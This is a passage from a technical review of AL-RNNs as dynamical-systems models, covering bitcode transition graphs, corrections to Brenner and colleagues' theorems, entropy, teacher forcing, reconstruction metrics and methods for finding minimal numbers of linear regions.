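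Two arrows leave node 1, so the graph does not determine the next bit, even though the network is deterministic. Gilpin explains that this is unavoidable for chaotic systems because a deterministic machine with finitely many states must eventually repeat itself. A finite-state machine can generate a sequence that never repeats only if it makes random choices.

Analysts usually run the network and record the transitions they see, as Tamura and Tanaka (2026) do for AL-RNNs in *From Redundancy to Minimality*. A short run can miss a rare transition. For example, if the slopes of the one-unit network are 1.63 and −1.63, the graph has a fourth arrow, from 0 to itself, but the network takes it only from states between −0.63 and about −0.613.

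Tamura and Tanaka also checked how often a trajectory crosses several boundaries at once. In 30 networks with ten ReLUs, trained on a model of a chaotic electronic circuit, 97.1% of the 7,233 changes of region flipped exactly one bit. Most arrows between different nodes therefore reflect a single ReLU switching. A coarser time step would make multiple crossings more common.

Making one ReLU linear simplifies the graph, because it deletes that ReLU's bit from every bitcode and merges the nodes that differed only in that bit. The smaller graph is only a candidate, so the network is then retrained to test whether an AL-RNN with fewer ReLUs can produce the dynamics.

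### Three theorems about AL-RNNs

Brenner and colleagues state three theorems that connect an AL-RNN's trajectories to their symbol sequences. They assume that trajectories do not run off to infinity and that the network is hyperbolic, by which they mean that no region matrix has an eigenvalue of absolute value exactly 1. Under these conditions:

1. A trajectory converges to a fixed point if and only if its bitcode stays the same from some step on.
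2. A trajectory converges to a $p$-cycle if and only if its bitcodes repeat with period $p$ from some step on.
3. A trajectory is asymptotically aperiodic, meaning that it approaches an orbit that never repeats, if and only if its sequence of bitcodes is aperiodic.

One direction of the first theorem is easy to prove. If a trajectory converges to a fixed point inside a region, it eventually gets too close to that point to leave the region again, so its bitcode is constant from then on.

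For the other direction, suppose the bitcode stays constant from some step on. The network then applies the same affine map at every step. If this map is hyperbolic, it has exactly one fixed point, and the displacement from that point splits into a part that shrinks and a part that grows. The growing part must be zero, because otherwise the trajectory would go to infinity. Only the shrinking part is left, so the trajectory converges to the fixed point.

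The second theorem applies the same argument to the combined affine map for $p$ steps, whose fixed points give the network's $p$-cycles.

The theorems identify the kind of motion but not its location, which matters for memory. In the gating network described earlier, the starting states $(0, 4)$ and $(0, 8)$ both produce the bit 1 forever, but the first unit ends up storing 2.5 in one case and 5 in the other. The theorems exclude that network because it has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. Brenner and colleagues point out that a trained network will almost never have such an eigenvalue. But an eigenvalue of 0.999 is possible, and two different stored values can then persist for hundreds of steps while producing identical bitcodes.

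### Testing the conditions

The first theorem holds only because Brenner and colleagues exclude states on the boundaries from the coding. For example, suppose a single unit has no offset, a slope of −0.5 below zero and a slope of −0.8 above. Starting from 1, its state goes to −0.8, 0.4, −0.32, 0.16 and so on, converging to the fixed point at 0. Its bits alternate forever because the fixed point lies on the boundary. A small offset would move the fixed point off the boundary. The bits would then look like those of a 2-cycle until the state was close enough to the fixed point, after which they would be constant.

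The third theorem is weaker than Brenner and colleagues' summary of it, that chaos corresponds to chaos, because an aperiodic trajectory can be quasi-periodic rather than chaotic, like an oscillation that never repeats after a whole number of steps. Suppose a state moves round a circle by the same irrational fraction of a turn at each step, and one boundary runs through the circle's centre. The state's bits never settle into a repeating pattern, but the motion is regular, and two nearby states stay equally close forever.

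Counting blocks of consecutive bits separates the two cases. The rotating state produces only 40 different blocks of 20 bits, while the chaotic one-unit network produces at least 3,325. In general, the rotation produces $2n$ different blocks of length $n$, while the network's count grows exponentially with $n$. A finite record cannot prove that a sequence is aperiodic, because the sequence may have a period longer than the record.

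The condition of hyperbolicity has a more serious gap. For the second theorem, the matrix that matters is the product of the region matrices along the cycle, and this product can have an eigenvalue of absolute value 1 even if none of its factors does. Consider the one-unit network

$$z_t = \begin{cases} 0.5\, z_{t-1} + 1 & \text{if } z_{t-1} \le 0 \\ -2\, z_{t-1} + 1 & \text{if } z_{t-1} > 0 . \end{cases}$$

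Neither slope of the map has absolute value 1 and no trajectory goes to infinity, so the map meets both conditions of the theorems. From 0.9, the state goes to −0.8, 0.6, −0.2 and back to 0.9. The state has period four, but its bits, 1010…, repeat every two steps. According to the second theorem, the trajectory should converge to a 2-cycle, but it stays on this 4-cycle.

Two steps from a state between 0.5 and 1 give

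$$z_{t+2} = 0.5\,(1 - 2 z_t) + 1 = 1.5 - z_t ,$$

a map with slope $0.5 \times (-2) = -1$. It reflects the state about 0.75. Starting at 0.75 gives a true 2-cycle, 0.75 and −0.5, but every other starting state between 0.5 and 1 has period four. Eisenmann and colleagues describe the same situation as a degenerate flip bifurcation, in which an eigenvalue is −1 and the combined map has infinitely many 2-cycles.

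They also define a centre bifurcation, in which a cycle has a pair of complex eigenvalues on the unit circle. Nearby states then rotate around the points of the cycle. If the angle of rotation is an irrational fraction of a turn, these states never repeat, although their bitcodes do. This also contradicts the third theorem.

In their proof of the second theorem, Brenner and colleagues write down the combined map and its product matrix but never require this matrix to be hyperbolic. They argue that an affine map cannot lead to an aperiodic orbit and conclude that the trajectory converges to a $p$-cycle, which overlooks the reflection and the rotation. They also infer that no region can be expanding in every direction, since the network would otherwise diverge. This is also false. The last example has slope −2 in its only direction above zero, but it stays bounded because the trajectory keeps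 leaving that region.

Both problems are easy to fix. The argument about growing and shrinking parts works without a contracting direction, because if every direction expands, the fixed point is the only bounded trajectory that stays in the region. The second theorem holds if the product matrix of every repeating sequence is hyperbolic.

An eigenvalue of exactly −1 is as unlikely for a product of matrices as for a single matrix, so few trained networks will violate the corrected condition. Eigenvalues close to −1 are a more practical concern. With a slope of −1.99 instead of −2, the 2-cycle is stable, but a deviation from it takes about 277 steps to halve. An analyst who looked at only a hundred steps would see an apparent 4-cycle whose bits have period two.

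### A graph can allow too much

The theorems are about the sequences that a network produces, but a transition graph can also contain paths that no trajectory follows. For example, the graph of the first one-unit network, with slopes 1.5 and −1.5, contains the loop 110, which takes the self-loop at node 1 once and then visits node 0. The network has no such cycle, since the fixed-point calculation for 110 gave only a virtual cycle.

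The graph allows the block 0110, but the bit sequence never contains it. After a 0, the state is at least 0.25, so the next bit is 1. The state after that is at most 0.625. If it is also positive, the following state is at least 0.0625, so 011 is always followed by another 1. The graph doesn't exclude 0110 because it includes only the current region, not the state's position within it.

Counting blocks measures how much the graph overstates:

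| Block length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the graph allows | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 21 |
| Blocks the network produces | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 16 |

The exponential rate at which such a count grows is the topological entropy. For a graph, it is the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that has a 1 for each arrow and a 0 elsewhere. With node 0 first and node 1 second, the matrix here is

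$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Its largest eigenvalue is the golden ratio, about 1.618, so the entropy of the graph is $\ln 1.618 \approx 0.481$. The network belongs to the family $1 - b\,|z|$ with $b = 1.5$. *Diabolical entropy* (Dobbs and Mihalache, 2016) gives the entropy of these maps as $\ln b$, which is about 0.405 here.

Giving the graph a longer memory brings its entropy closer to $\ln 1.5$. If each node stands for the last three bits instead of one, we can delete the single arrow that would produce 0110, which lowers the entropy to about 0.414. Longer blocks reduce it further, but no finite graph gives exactly $\ln 1.5$, because its matrix would need a largest eigenvalue of 1.5. The matrix has whole-number entries, so its eigenvalues are roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients and leading coefficient 1. Any rational root of such a polynomial is a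 whole number, so 1.5 can't be an eigenvalue.

The one-unit network shows that a finite list of forbidden blocks does not always completely define the allowed sequences of an AL-RNN. Brenner and colleagues assume that it does when they treat these sequences as a shift of finite type. Their three theorems still hold because the arguments use individual trajectories and do not depend on such a list.

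### Markov partitions

A graph describes the dynamics exactly if its regions form a Markov partition. For a map on an interval, this means that each region's image consists of whole regions, apart from their endpoints. Every arrow then leads to all of the next region, so the trajectory can continue along any arrow that leaves it. The one-unit network maps the region from −0.5 to 0 onto the interval from 0.25 to 1, which covers only part of the positive region. The states that would continue with 10 lie between 0 and about 0.22, just outside that interval.

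Changing the slopes to 1.618 and −1.618 (the golden ratio again) makes the partition Markov. The attractor then runs from −0.618 to 1. Its negative part maps onto the whole positive part, and its positive part maps onto both parts. The graph has the same three arrows as before, but now the network can follow every path in it, and both entropies are 0.481. The virtual 3-cycles also reach the boundary at these slopes.

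The turning point of the map, $z = 0$, goes to 1, then −0.618, then back to 0. For periodic paths like this one, *On the entropy devil's staircase in a family of gap-tent maps* gives the entropy as the logarithm of the largest root of a polynomial whose coefficients are all 1 or −1, which here is $s^2 - s - 1$. At slope 1.5 the turning point never returns. Its path is 1, −1/2, 1/4, 5/8, 1/16, 29/32 and so on, and the denominator doubles at every step, so no value can occur twice.

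All slopes above 1 and up to 1.618 give the same three arrows in the transition graph. At a slope of 1.1, the network's entropy is 0.095, about a fifth of the graph's. Two networks can therefore have identical transition graphs even though one is much more chaotic than the other.

In higher dimensions, states that differ only along a contracting direction can produce the same future bitcodes forever. If the map is invertible, past bitcodes can help distinguish such states. Brenner and colleagues therefore define a Markov partition using sequences that extend in both directions. Each allowed sequence must belong to exactly one state, and the sequences must form a shift of finite type. They do not claim that an AL-RNN's linear regions meet this definition. They consider it desirable but think it may be too demanding, because it may require far more regions, so they settle for the three theorems.

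Training does not push a network to satisfy the condition either. It places the boundaries where they help the model fit the data, and the loss does not reward a region whose image ends exactly at a boundary. An analyst should therefore treat each arrow as a possible step and check longer paths against simulated trajectories, or solve the cycle equation if the path is a loop.

### Entropy and Lyapunov exponents

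The Lyapunov exponent of the one-unit network is also $\ln 1.5$, the same as its topological entropy. In other systems, the two can differ. Pesin's formula, which Gilpin presents as the link between chaos and information, equates the sum of a system's positive Lyapunov exponents with its Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy. Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy weights sequences by how often they occur, while topological entropy counts every possible sequence equally, so topological entropy is never the smaller of the two and is often larger.

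Dobbs and Mihalache prove that, for almost every $a$ between −2 and ¼, the quadratic map $x^2 + a$ has a smaller Lyapunov exponent along the path of its turning point than its topological entropy. In some of these maps, almost all trajectories settle into a stable 3-cycle and the exponent is negative, but the entropy is 0.481 because infinitely many unstable orbits remain.

Brenner and colleagues report in a footnote, without giving a coefficient, that the entropy of the symbol sequences "correlated highly" with the largest Lyapunov exponent in their smallest AL-RNNs. Some correlation is expected because more chaotic systems tend to produce more varied sequences. The reported correlation supports using bitcodes to rank models by how chaotic they are, but not to determine the exponent's value. The estimate can also depend on the method. For the one-unit network, single arrows give 0.481 and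 three-bit nodes give 0.414, while the true value is 0.405.

### Adding transition frequencies

An ordinary transition graph uses the same arrow for rare and frequent transitions. Brenner and colleagues therefore also draw "geometrical graphs", in which the distances between nodes depend on how often the network moves from one region to another. They take the node coordinates from the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the strengths of the connections. These coordinates place strongly connected nodes close together.

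In their model of the Lorenz system with eight ReLUs, the resulting layout resembles the shape of the attractor, although the method uses only the transitions and not the positions of the states. They drew the graph without the arrows from each node to itself and without the direction of the others, so it doesn't show how long the trajectory stays in a region or which way it travels around the attractor. The underlying table of transitions contains both.

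Adding transition frequencies to the graph does not remove its excess paths. The one-unit network is in its negative region about 24% of the time, and after a 1 the next bit is 0 in about 32% of cases. A random process with these transition probabilities produces information at a rate of 0.474 per step, only slightly below the plain graph's 0.481 and still well above the network's 0.405. After a 0, the random process produces exactly two 1s and then another 0 more than a fifth of the time, a sequence the network never produces.

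## How few regions does a model need?

An AL-RNN with two ReLU units has at most four regions, few enough to study one by one. Such a small model can fail because four regions are too few to reproduce the system, or because training doesn't find the right weights even though four regions would be enough.

### Why gradients explode on chaotic data

Gradient descent needs the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. A small change in a weight alters the state at some step $r$, and the alteration passes through all later steps until it affects the prediction at step $t$. By the chain rule, the derivative therefore contains the product

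$$\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial z_r} = J_t J_{t-1} \cdots J_{r+1} .$$

Backpropagation through time multiplies the Jacobians of successive steps, which in a PLRNN are region matrices. The same product defines the largest Lyapunov exponent. A model that reproduces chaos has a positive exponent, so its gradients grow exponentially with the length of the training sequence. In the one-unit network with slopes 1.5 and −1.5, fifty steps multiply the gradient by about 640 million. Its sign depends on whether the state was above zero an odd or an even number of times, so the gradient is useless for deciding which way to change the weights.

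Mikhaeil and colleagues prove that gradients stay bounded if a recurrent network converges to a stable fixed point or cycle, and that they diverge for almost every starting state if it converges to a chaotic attractor. The result for chaotic attractors also covers gated networks such as the LSTM, which are designed to keep gradients under control. Some other methods restrict the weight matrix so that gradients can't explode, but the restricted network can't produce chaos.

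### Teacher forcing

The usual remedy is to correct the network during training. In sparse teacher forcing, the network runs freely for $\tau$ steps, and then a state inferred from the data replaces its latent state. If the whole state is replaced, later states no longer depend on earlier ones, so the product of Jacobians has at most $\tau$ factors. With $\tau = 8$, the one-unit network's gradient grows by a factor of about 26 at most. A very short interval would also keep gradients small, but the network would then be trained only on very short free runs. Brenner and colleagues use 16 steps for the Lorenz system and 8 for the Rössler system, another chaotic system with three variables.

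Inferring a latent state from data normally requires inverting the readout. Identity teacher forcing avoids this by using the first $N$ latent units as the model's predictions of the $N$ observed variables. Every $\tau$ steps, the observed values replace these predictions, while the other $M - N$ units keep their values. Gradients can still flow through the units that are not replaced, but the corrections keep the trajectory close to the data.

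The readout units in an AL-RNN are linear because Brenner and colleagues found that this worked better. The loss compares only these units with data, not the ReLU units. Training therefore places the region boundaries wherever they improve the readout units' predictions, without tying them directly to features of the recording.

Hess and colleagues' generalised teacher forcing usually makes a partial correction at every step. If the data-inferred state has weight $\alpha$, this correction multiplies every Jacobian by $1 - \alpha$. For the one-unit network, $\alpha = 1/3$ reduces the absolute value of each slope to 1, so the gradient neither grows nor shrinks. All these methods switch the forcing off after training.

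### What a forced loss measures

A forced loss measures the error of a model that is repeatedly corrected, but the researcher wants a model that runs by itself. In *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes*, Herz, Durstewitz and Koppe examine the consequences of this mismatch. Ordinary Bayesian inference multiplies a prior distribution over the weights by the likelihood of the data. Generalised Bayesian inference replaces the likelihood with $\exp(-\beta L)$, where $L$ can be any loss and $\beta$ sets its influence. Identity teacher forcing fits this scheme, but the resulting distribution over weights differs from the one that the free-running model's likelihood would give.

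The two distributions can differ greatly in how sharply they seem to pin down the weights. To obtain a likelihood, Herz and colleagues add noise to the AL-RNN and make each bit random, so that near a boundary it can be either 0 or 1. Suppose that, given the data, a bit is 1 with probability $p$. Let $s_1$ and $s_0$ be the gradients of the log-likelihood for the two values of the bit. Uncertainty about the bit then lowers the curvature of the log-likelihood by

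$$p(1-p)\,(s_1 - s_0)(s_1 - s_0)^\top .$$

The reduction is largest when $p = 1/2$ and the two values require very different weights. Teacher forcing follows a single sequence of bits and omits this term. For AL-RNNs trained on Lorenz data, the total curvature under forcing was about 10 to 1,000 times that of the likelihood. Most directions in weight space were not sharper, so the excess is concentrated in a few. Error bars calculated from a forced loss could be far too narrow in those directions.

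Training on the likelihood instead does not guarantee better dynamics. Herz and colleagues took 12 AL-RNNs already trained with forcing and adjusted them to maximise the likelihood of short windows of data. The likelihood of new data improved, but the attractors became less accurate. The largest Lyapunov exponent, which had been nearly correct, fell far below its true value, so the models had become more stable and less chaotic. Herz and colleagues measured the attractors and the exponent with the noise off and the boundaries sharp, although the adjustment had used noise and soft boundaries. Noise may have supplied some of the variability that chaos supplied before, so the test probably exaggerates the damage.

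### Measuring a reconstruction

Researchers therefore judge a reconstruction by its long-term behaviour. The first of two common measures compares the shapes of the attractors. It divides the space of observed variables into boxes and counts how often the system and the freely running model visit each one. If $p_k$ is the fraction of the system's states in box $k$ and $q_k$ is the model's, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

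$$D_{\text{stsp}} = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k} .$$

The score is zero if all the fractions agree. If the system spends half its time in each of two boxes and the model spends 90% of its time in one and 10% in the other, the score is 0.51. For three variables, Brenner and colleagues divide each axis into 30 intervals, which makes 27,000 boxes, and run the model for 100,000 steps.

The sum would be infinite if the system visited a box that the model never did. Tamura and Tanaka avoid this by adding a small constant to every box. They also discard model states outside the range of the data, so excursions beyond that range do not worsen the score. Choices like these affect the score, so values from different papers are not directly comparable.

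The second measure concerns timing. A power spectrum gives the share of a signal's variance at each frequency. If $F$ and $G$ are the smoothed and normalised spectra of the system and the model, their Hellinger distance is

$$D_H = \sqrt{1 - \int \sqrt{F(\omega)\, G(\omega)}\; d\omega} ,$$

averaged over the observed variables. It ranges from 0 for identical spectra to 1 for spectra with no overlap. A model that went round the attractor too fast could score well on $D_{\text{stsp}}$ but not on $D_H$. Neither measure can tell a trajectory from the same trajectory run backwards.

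By these measures, restricting the number of ReLUs reduces accuracy only slightly. Brenner and colleagues report a median $D_{\text{stsp}}$ of 0.34 for AL-RNNs on the Lorenz system, compared with 0.26 for shallow PLRNNs and 0.46 for LSTMs with more than three times as many parameters. On a 20-variable chaotic system, the AL-RNN and the shallow PLRNN had nearly equal values of 1.64 and 1.68.

### Two regions for Rössler, three for Lorenz

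To find out how much nonlinearity each system needs, Brenner and colleagues fixed the number of units at 20 and varied the number of ReLUs, $P$. Reconstruction quality improved sharply at $P = 1$ for the Rössler system and at $P = 2$ for the Lorenz system. Further ReLUs helped less, and a third made the Lorenz results slightly worse. Linear units could not replace the second ReLU on the Lorenz system, since adding them at $P = 1$ did not improve the reconstruction at all. At $P = 2$, adding them helped up to a point.

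A second method led to the same number for the Lorenz system. It gives every unit a slope of 1 above zero and a trainable slope below zero, so a unit is linear when its trainable slope is also 1. A penalty pushes the trainable slopes towards 1, and a unit stays nonlinear only if that improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. When Brenner and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, the first optimum consistently had two nonlinear units.

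The Rössler system has a single nonlinear term. Its equations are

$$\dot x = -y - z, \qquad \dot y = x + 0.2\,y, \qquad \dot z = 0.2 + z\,(x - 5.7) .$$

While $z$ is small, the trajectory spirals outwards in the plane of $x$ and $y$. Once $x$ exceeds 5.7, $z$ grows rapidly, and the trajectory loops above the plane and returns near the centre. The AL-RNN with one ReLU has a region for each part of this motion. In the first region, the fixed point is an unstable spiral, so trajectories circle it at a growing distance until they cross the boundary. In the second region, they make about half a turn, almost at right angles to the plane, and then return to the first. The outward spiral separates nearby trajectories and the return folds them together again, much as the two slopes of the tent map do.

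The AL-RNN for the Lorenz system uses only three of its four regions. Two cover the lobes of the attractor, each with an unstable spiral point at its centre. The third lies between them and contains a saddle. A trajectory circles in one lobe with growing amplitude until it enters the middle region, where the saddle directs it to one lobe or the other. Small differences between trajectories can therefore send them to different lobes. The transition graph also shows the saddle region distributing trajectories between the lobes.

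In 2006, Amaral, Letellier and Aguirre built piecewise-linear models of the Rössler and Lorenz attractors by hand, using two regions for Rössler and three for Lorenz. According to Brenner and colleagues, the trained networks closely match these models. This is strong evidence that training can find a minimal description by itself, at least for systems this simple. Repeated training runs also placed the regions almost identically.

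### The right topology is not yet the right shape

These small models have the right fixed points and routes between them, which Brenner and colleagues call topological agreement. They need more regions to reproduce the attractor's exact shape and timing. A Rössler model with ten ReLUs among 30 units achieved a $D_{\text{stsp}}$ of 0.08 and a $D_H$ of 0.06, which is close to perfect.

The additional regions are unevenly distributed. Four were enough for the spiral in the $x$–$y$ plane, where the Rössler equations are nearly linear. Most of the others covered the loop above the plane, where the product of $z$ and $x$ matters. Regions therefore cluster where the system is most strongly curved, and the smaller ones may represent details of shape rather than separate mechanisms.

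Trained networks also visit far fewer regions than they have. A Rössler model with 20 units, ten of them ReLUs, has 1,024 regions but visited only 45, and four of these contained 80% of its trajectory. Searching only the visited regions for fixed points means solving 45 equations instead of 1,024. For 10-cycles, the same restriction reduces the number of candidates from about $10^{30}$ to $3 \times 10^{16}$. The transition graph rules out many of these, but there are still far too many for an exhaustive search. Restricting the search can also miss a saddle in an unvisited region, even one whose stable manifold forms a basin boundary.

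The latent space has more dimensions than the data, so two states that are close together in the observed variables could be in different regions. Brenner and colleagues compared such states and found that only 6% belonged to different regions in the larger Rössler model, and 4% in a Lorenz model with eight ReLUs. The regions therefore appear as fairly distinct patches on the observed attractor.

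How many ReLUs to use depends on the purpose. Stopping where quality first improves sharply gives the simplest account of the mechanism, while adding ReLUs until quality levels off gives a better simulator. Researchers knew the minimal models for the Lorenz and Rössler systems in advance. For recorded data, Brenner and colleagues say that how to tell whether a small model is both topologically correct and minimal remains an open question.

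### Fixed points set a lower limit

Tamura and Tanaka give a partial answer by counting fixed points. A region whose matrix does not have 1 as an eigenvalue contains at most one fixed point. A model that reproduces $Q$ separate fixed points therefore needs at least $Q$ regions. Since $P$ ReLUs make at most $2^P$ regions, it also needs

$$P \ge \lceil \log_2 Q \rceil$$

ReLUs, where the brackets mean rounding up. The proof assumes that no fixed point lies exactly on a boundary. To apply the limit to visited regions, it also assumes that the trajectory visits every fixed point's region, though not necessarily the fixed point itself.

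The Lorenz system has three fixed points, the saddle and the centres of the two lobes. Each linear region can have at most one isolated fixed point, so a model needs at least three regions, and therefore at least two ReLUs, to reproduce them all. The AL-RNN of Brenner and colleagues uses exactly three regions and two ReLUs. The recurrent SLDS of Linderman and colleagues used only two linear rules, one for each lobe, so it can reproduce at most two of the three as isolated fixed points.

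### Training a large network and shrinking it

Three or five regions could suffice, but Tamura and Tanaka found that networks near the lower limit often failed to learn the system. Larger networks learned it reliably but used many more regions. They therefore train a network with ten ReLUs, called the parent, and then remove nonlinearity from it step by step.

They first run the parent, record the regions it visits, and calculate which of them contain a fixed point. Then they consider making one ReLU linear, which deletes its bit and merges the regions that differed only there. Two regions may merge unless both contain a fixed point, since the merged region could hold only one. Here is a small made-up example with three ReLUs:

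| Region in the parent | Has a fixed point | Bit 1 deleted | Bit 3 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | yes | 01 | 00 |
| 011 | no | 11 | 01 |
| 111 | yes | 11 | 11 |
| 110 | yes | 10 | 11 |

Deleting bit 1 merges 011 with 111, which is allowed because only 111 has a fixed point. This leaves two ReLUs and three regions, one for each fixed point, so the model reaches both lower limits. Deleting bit 3 is not allowed because it would merge 111 with 110, which both have fixed points.

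The algorithm tries every sequence of deletions. It abandons a sequence as soon as two fixed-point regions merge, because deleting more bits cannot separate them. Ten ReLUs give at most 1,024 combinations, which took a median of 0.2 seconds to search. With 14 ReLUs, the search took about 10 seconds.

A permitted merger is only a candidate for a smaller model. When ReLU $j$ becomes linear, its column of the region matrix takes the value it had when the unit was on, in every region. Where the bit was 0, the next state therefore changes by $w_j z_j$, which can be large. In the example, deleting bit 1 changes the dynamics in region 001 even though 001 doesn't merge with anything, so the region's fixed point may move or disappear.

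The smaller network therefore needs retraining. It starts with the parent's weights, and over the first 200 epochs each selected unit changes gradually from a ReLU to a linear unit:

$$\phi_a(x) = (1-a)\max(0, x) + a\,x ,$$

with $a$ rising from 0 to 1. For the attractor tasks, the parent acts as the teacher. The small network learns to match the parent's latent states and, for the remaining ReLUs, their signs, and every 128 steps the parent's state replaces its own.

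### How often it works

Tamura and Tanaka tested the method on four chaotic systems and two memory tasks, with 30 parents for each. Three of the systems are variants of Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit whose attractor has several spiral lobes, or scrolls. In the three-scroll version, the fixed points satisfy $0.05x + 0.6 \sin x = 0$, which has five solutions within the attractor's range, at 0, ±3.43 and ±5.78. The fourth, the Dadras system, has an attractor with four wings. In the memory tasks, a network stores two or three bits that brief pulses can set to +1 or −1.

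| Task | Target fixed points | Success, direct training | Success, reduction and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chua, 3 scrolls | 5 | 23% | 82% |
| Chua, 4 scrolls | 7 | 3% | 49% |
| Chua, 5 scrolls | 9 | 3% | 8% |
| Dadras | 5 | 0% | 15% |
| 2-bit memory | 4 stable | 48% | 92% |
| 3-bit memory | 8 stable | 29% | 78% |

A model succeeds on a chaotic system if it has the right number of fixed points in visited regions and visits exactly the minimal number of regions. This minimum is five, seven and nine for the Chua systems. For Dadras it is six, the fewest that Tamura and Tanaka observed. A model succeeds on a memory task if it has the right number of stable fixed points, each close to one combination of stored bits, with no condition on the number of regions. Both methods use four ReLUs for two bits and six for three.

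The gains are large for the three- and four-scroll systems and for memory. For five scrolls, only one of 30 direct training runs succeeded (3%), so the difference from 8% is weak evidence. The main obstacle is often the reduction rather than the retraining. Only 16 of the 30 four-scroll parents had a suitable reduction, and the rest count as failures. Among those 16, retraining succeeded in over 90% of cases on average. Only five parents qualified for five scrolls and eight for Dadras, and retraining succeeded about half the time for these parents.

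A control experiment shows that the choice of ReLUs matters. Tamura and Tanaka also linearised other, equally large sets of ReLUs in the same parent networks. After the same retraining, 21% of these networks succeeded on the three-scroll system, compared with about 80% of the networks that the reduction had selected. On the four-scroll system, the figures were 14% and 71%.

The gradual change to linear units also matters for the Chua systems. On three scrolls, success was only 14% when the selected units became linear suddenly and without guidance from the parent's latent states and signs. Either the gradual change or the guidance alone raised it to roughly 70% or more, and the two together did somewhat better. On the memory tasks, a sudden change worked about as well as a gradual one.

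Training 30 parents takes a lot of computing time, but so do repeated failures. Tamura and Tanaka estimate that a first success on the four-scroll system takes 94 hours of computing with their method and 331 with direct training that starts from the lower limit on $P$. For three scrolls, they estimate that their method takes only slightly less time than direct training, 105 hours compared with 111.

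### Right number, wrong places

The success criterion for the chaotic systems uses the number of fixed points but not their positions. Tamura and Tanaka checked the positions separately by matching each of the system's fixed points to one in the model, allowing an error of a quarter of the smallest distance between any two of the system's fixed points. The retrained networks recovered 99% of the positions for three scrolls, 96% for four and 81% for five. They recovered only 22% for Dadras, so a Dadras model can have five fixed points with most of them in the wrong place.

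Directly trained networks also misplace fixed points. In those trained on the Dadras system, the number of fixed points was nearly always right over a wide range of $P$, but even the larger networks recovered only about 60% of the positions. Recordings of a chaotic attractor may contain little information about fixed points that trajectories rarely approach, which could explain why training places them inaccurately. The reduction protects all of the parent's fixed points, including misplaced ones.

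Among the successful memory networks, all stable fixed points were in the right places, but not all the saddles were. Tamura and Tanaka compare the saddles with those of a regular grid on which every stored value is −1, 0 or +1. The retrained networks had 55% of the grid's saddles for two bits and 41% for three, compared with 37% and 28% for their parent networks, so shrinking the network made its arrangement more regular. But the task doesn't require this grid. The three-bit grid has 27 points, 12 of them with a single unstable direction, whereas Sussillo and Barak found 26 fixed points in their network, 16 of them with a single unstable direction. A missing grid point may mean that the network switches between memories in another way.

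### What the lower limit leaves open

The formula's minimum can be too low, because a model may need regions that contain no fixed point. The Dadras system has five fixed points, but the smallest models that Tamura and Tanaka found have a sixth region that directs the flow between the others. The extreme case is a system with one unstable fixed point and a stable cycle around it. The formula gives a minimum of one region and no ReLUs, but a linear map can't have an isolated cycle, so the model needs more than one region.

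A model may also be unable to reach both limits at once. Nine fixed points require at least four ReLUs, but seven of the ten nine-region candidates for the five-scroll system kept six. In the memory tasks, the reduction preserves the parent's saddles as well as its stable states, so fewer than six ReLUs might be enough to store three bits.

The smaller graph also does not determine the final dynamics. In three examples, the reduced graph had connections beyond those of a simple chain, but after retraining the network moved along a chain with the same number of regions. An analyst should therefore redraw the transition graph after retraining.

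For an unknown system, $Q$ has to be estimated from the trained parents. Tamura and Tanaka use the most common number of fixed points among them. They also find the most common number of regions among the permitted reductions at a given $P$. This gives the minimal numbers for three of the chaotic systems, but 11 instead of 9 for five scrolls.

The reduced networks reproduced the attractors better than networks trained directly with few ReLUs, but generally less well than the networks they were reduced from.

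### One parameter and two thousand regions

Having few regions is different from having few parameters. The difference is clearest in work on zero-shot reconstruction, where a model receives a stretch of data (the context) from a system it has never seen and continues it without further training. *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz, 2026) starts from DynaMix, which blends the predictions of several AL-RNNs and has about 10,000 parameters, and simplifies it step by step. The ReLUs in the AL-RNNs can be removed because comparing the current state with the context already supplies enough nonlinearity.

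The final model, DynaBase, has two parameters, and its best fits lie close to a version with only one:

$$z_{t+1} = \alpha\,(z_t - c_s) + c_{s+1} .$$

Here $c_s$ is the context point nearest to the current state, and $c_{s+1}$ is the point that followed it in the data. The model's next state is $c_{s+1}$ plus $\alpha$ times the current state's deviation from $c_s$. With $\alpha = 0$, the model repeats parts of the context and ends in a cycle, so it cannot produce chaos. With $\alpha$ above 1, deviations grow until another context point is nearer, and the motion can be chaotic but bounded.

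On 54 chaotic systems, DynaBase matched or outperformed much larger models and networks trained separately on each system. Its results again depended strongly on the training objective. Minimising one-step prediction error gave values of $\alpha$ below 1, outside the chaotic range, while minimising $D_{\text{stsp}}$ gave a median of about 1.01. The correlation between the model's largest Lyapunov exponents and the true ones was 0.90 with $D_{\text{stsp}}$ and 0.18 with one-step error.

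DynaBase is also piecewise linear. Each of its regions is the set of states that share the same nearest context point, so a context of 2,000 points gives it nearly 2,000 regions, and more data would give it more. All the regions have the same region matrix, $\alpha$ times the identity, and differ only in their constant terms. Unlike the map of an AL-RNN, DynaBase's map is generally discontinuous at the boundaries between regions.

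The region matrices therefore contain almost no information about a particular system. At $\alpha = 1.01$, every region expands by 1% per step in every direction, whether the context comes from the Lorenz system or another one. The fixed points are no more informative. Each lies at $c_s - 100\,(c_{s+1} - c_s)$, a hundred step lengths behind the context point and usually far outside the cell, so nearly all of them are virtual. The lower limit of Tamura and Tanaka assumes that a model reproduces the system's fixed points, so it does not constrain DynaBase. By contrast, the three regions of the Lorenz AL-RNN are informative because each has its own matrix and its own role in the motion.

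## What have bitcodes shown about networks trained on tasks?

When an AL-RNN reconstructs the Lorenz system, an analyst can compare its regions with the known parts of the attractor. For a network trained on a task, the analyst knows the required output but has no such attractor for comparison, and so must infer what each region contributes from the network's behaviour.

Brenner and Koppe train AL-RNNs with different numbers of ReLU units, $P$, on the same task. If accuracy rises sharply between $P = 0$ and $P = 1$, the recurrence benefits from at least one switch. They then record which bitcodes a trained network visits and look for regions that coincide with a class, a rule or a phase of the task. Each network has a single recurrent layer and a linear readout. Text, images and audio first pass through a nonlinear encoder, so on those tasks a network with $P = 0$ is linear only in its recurrence.

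### A penalty that favours slow modes

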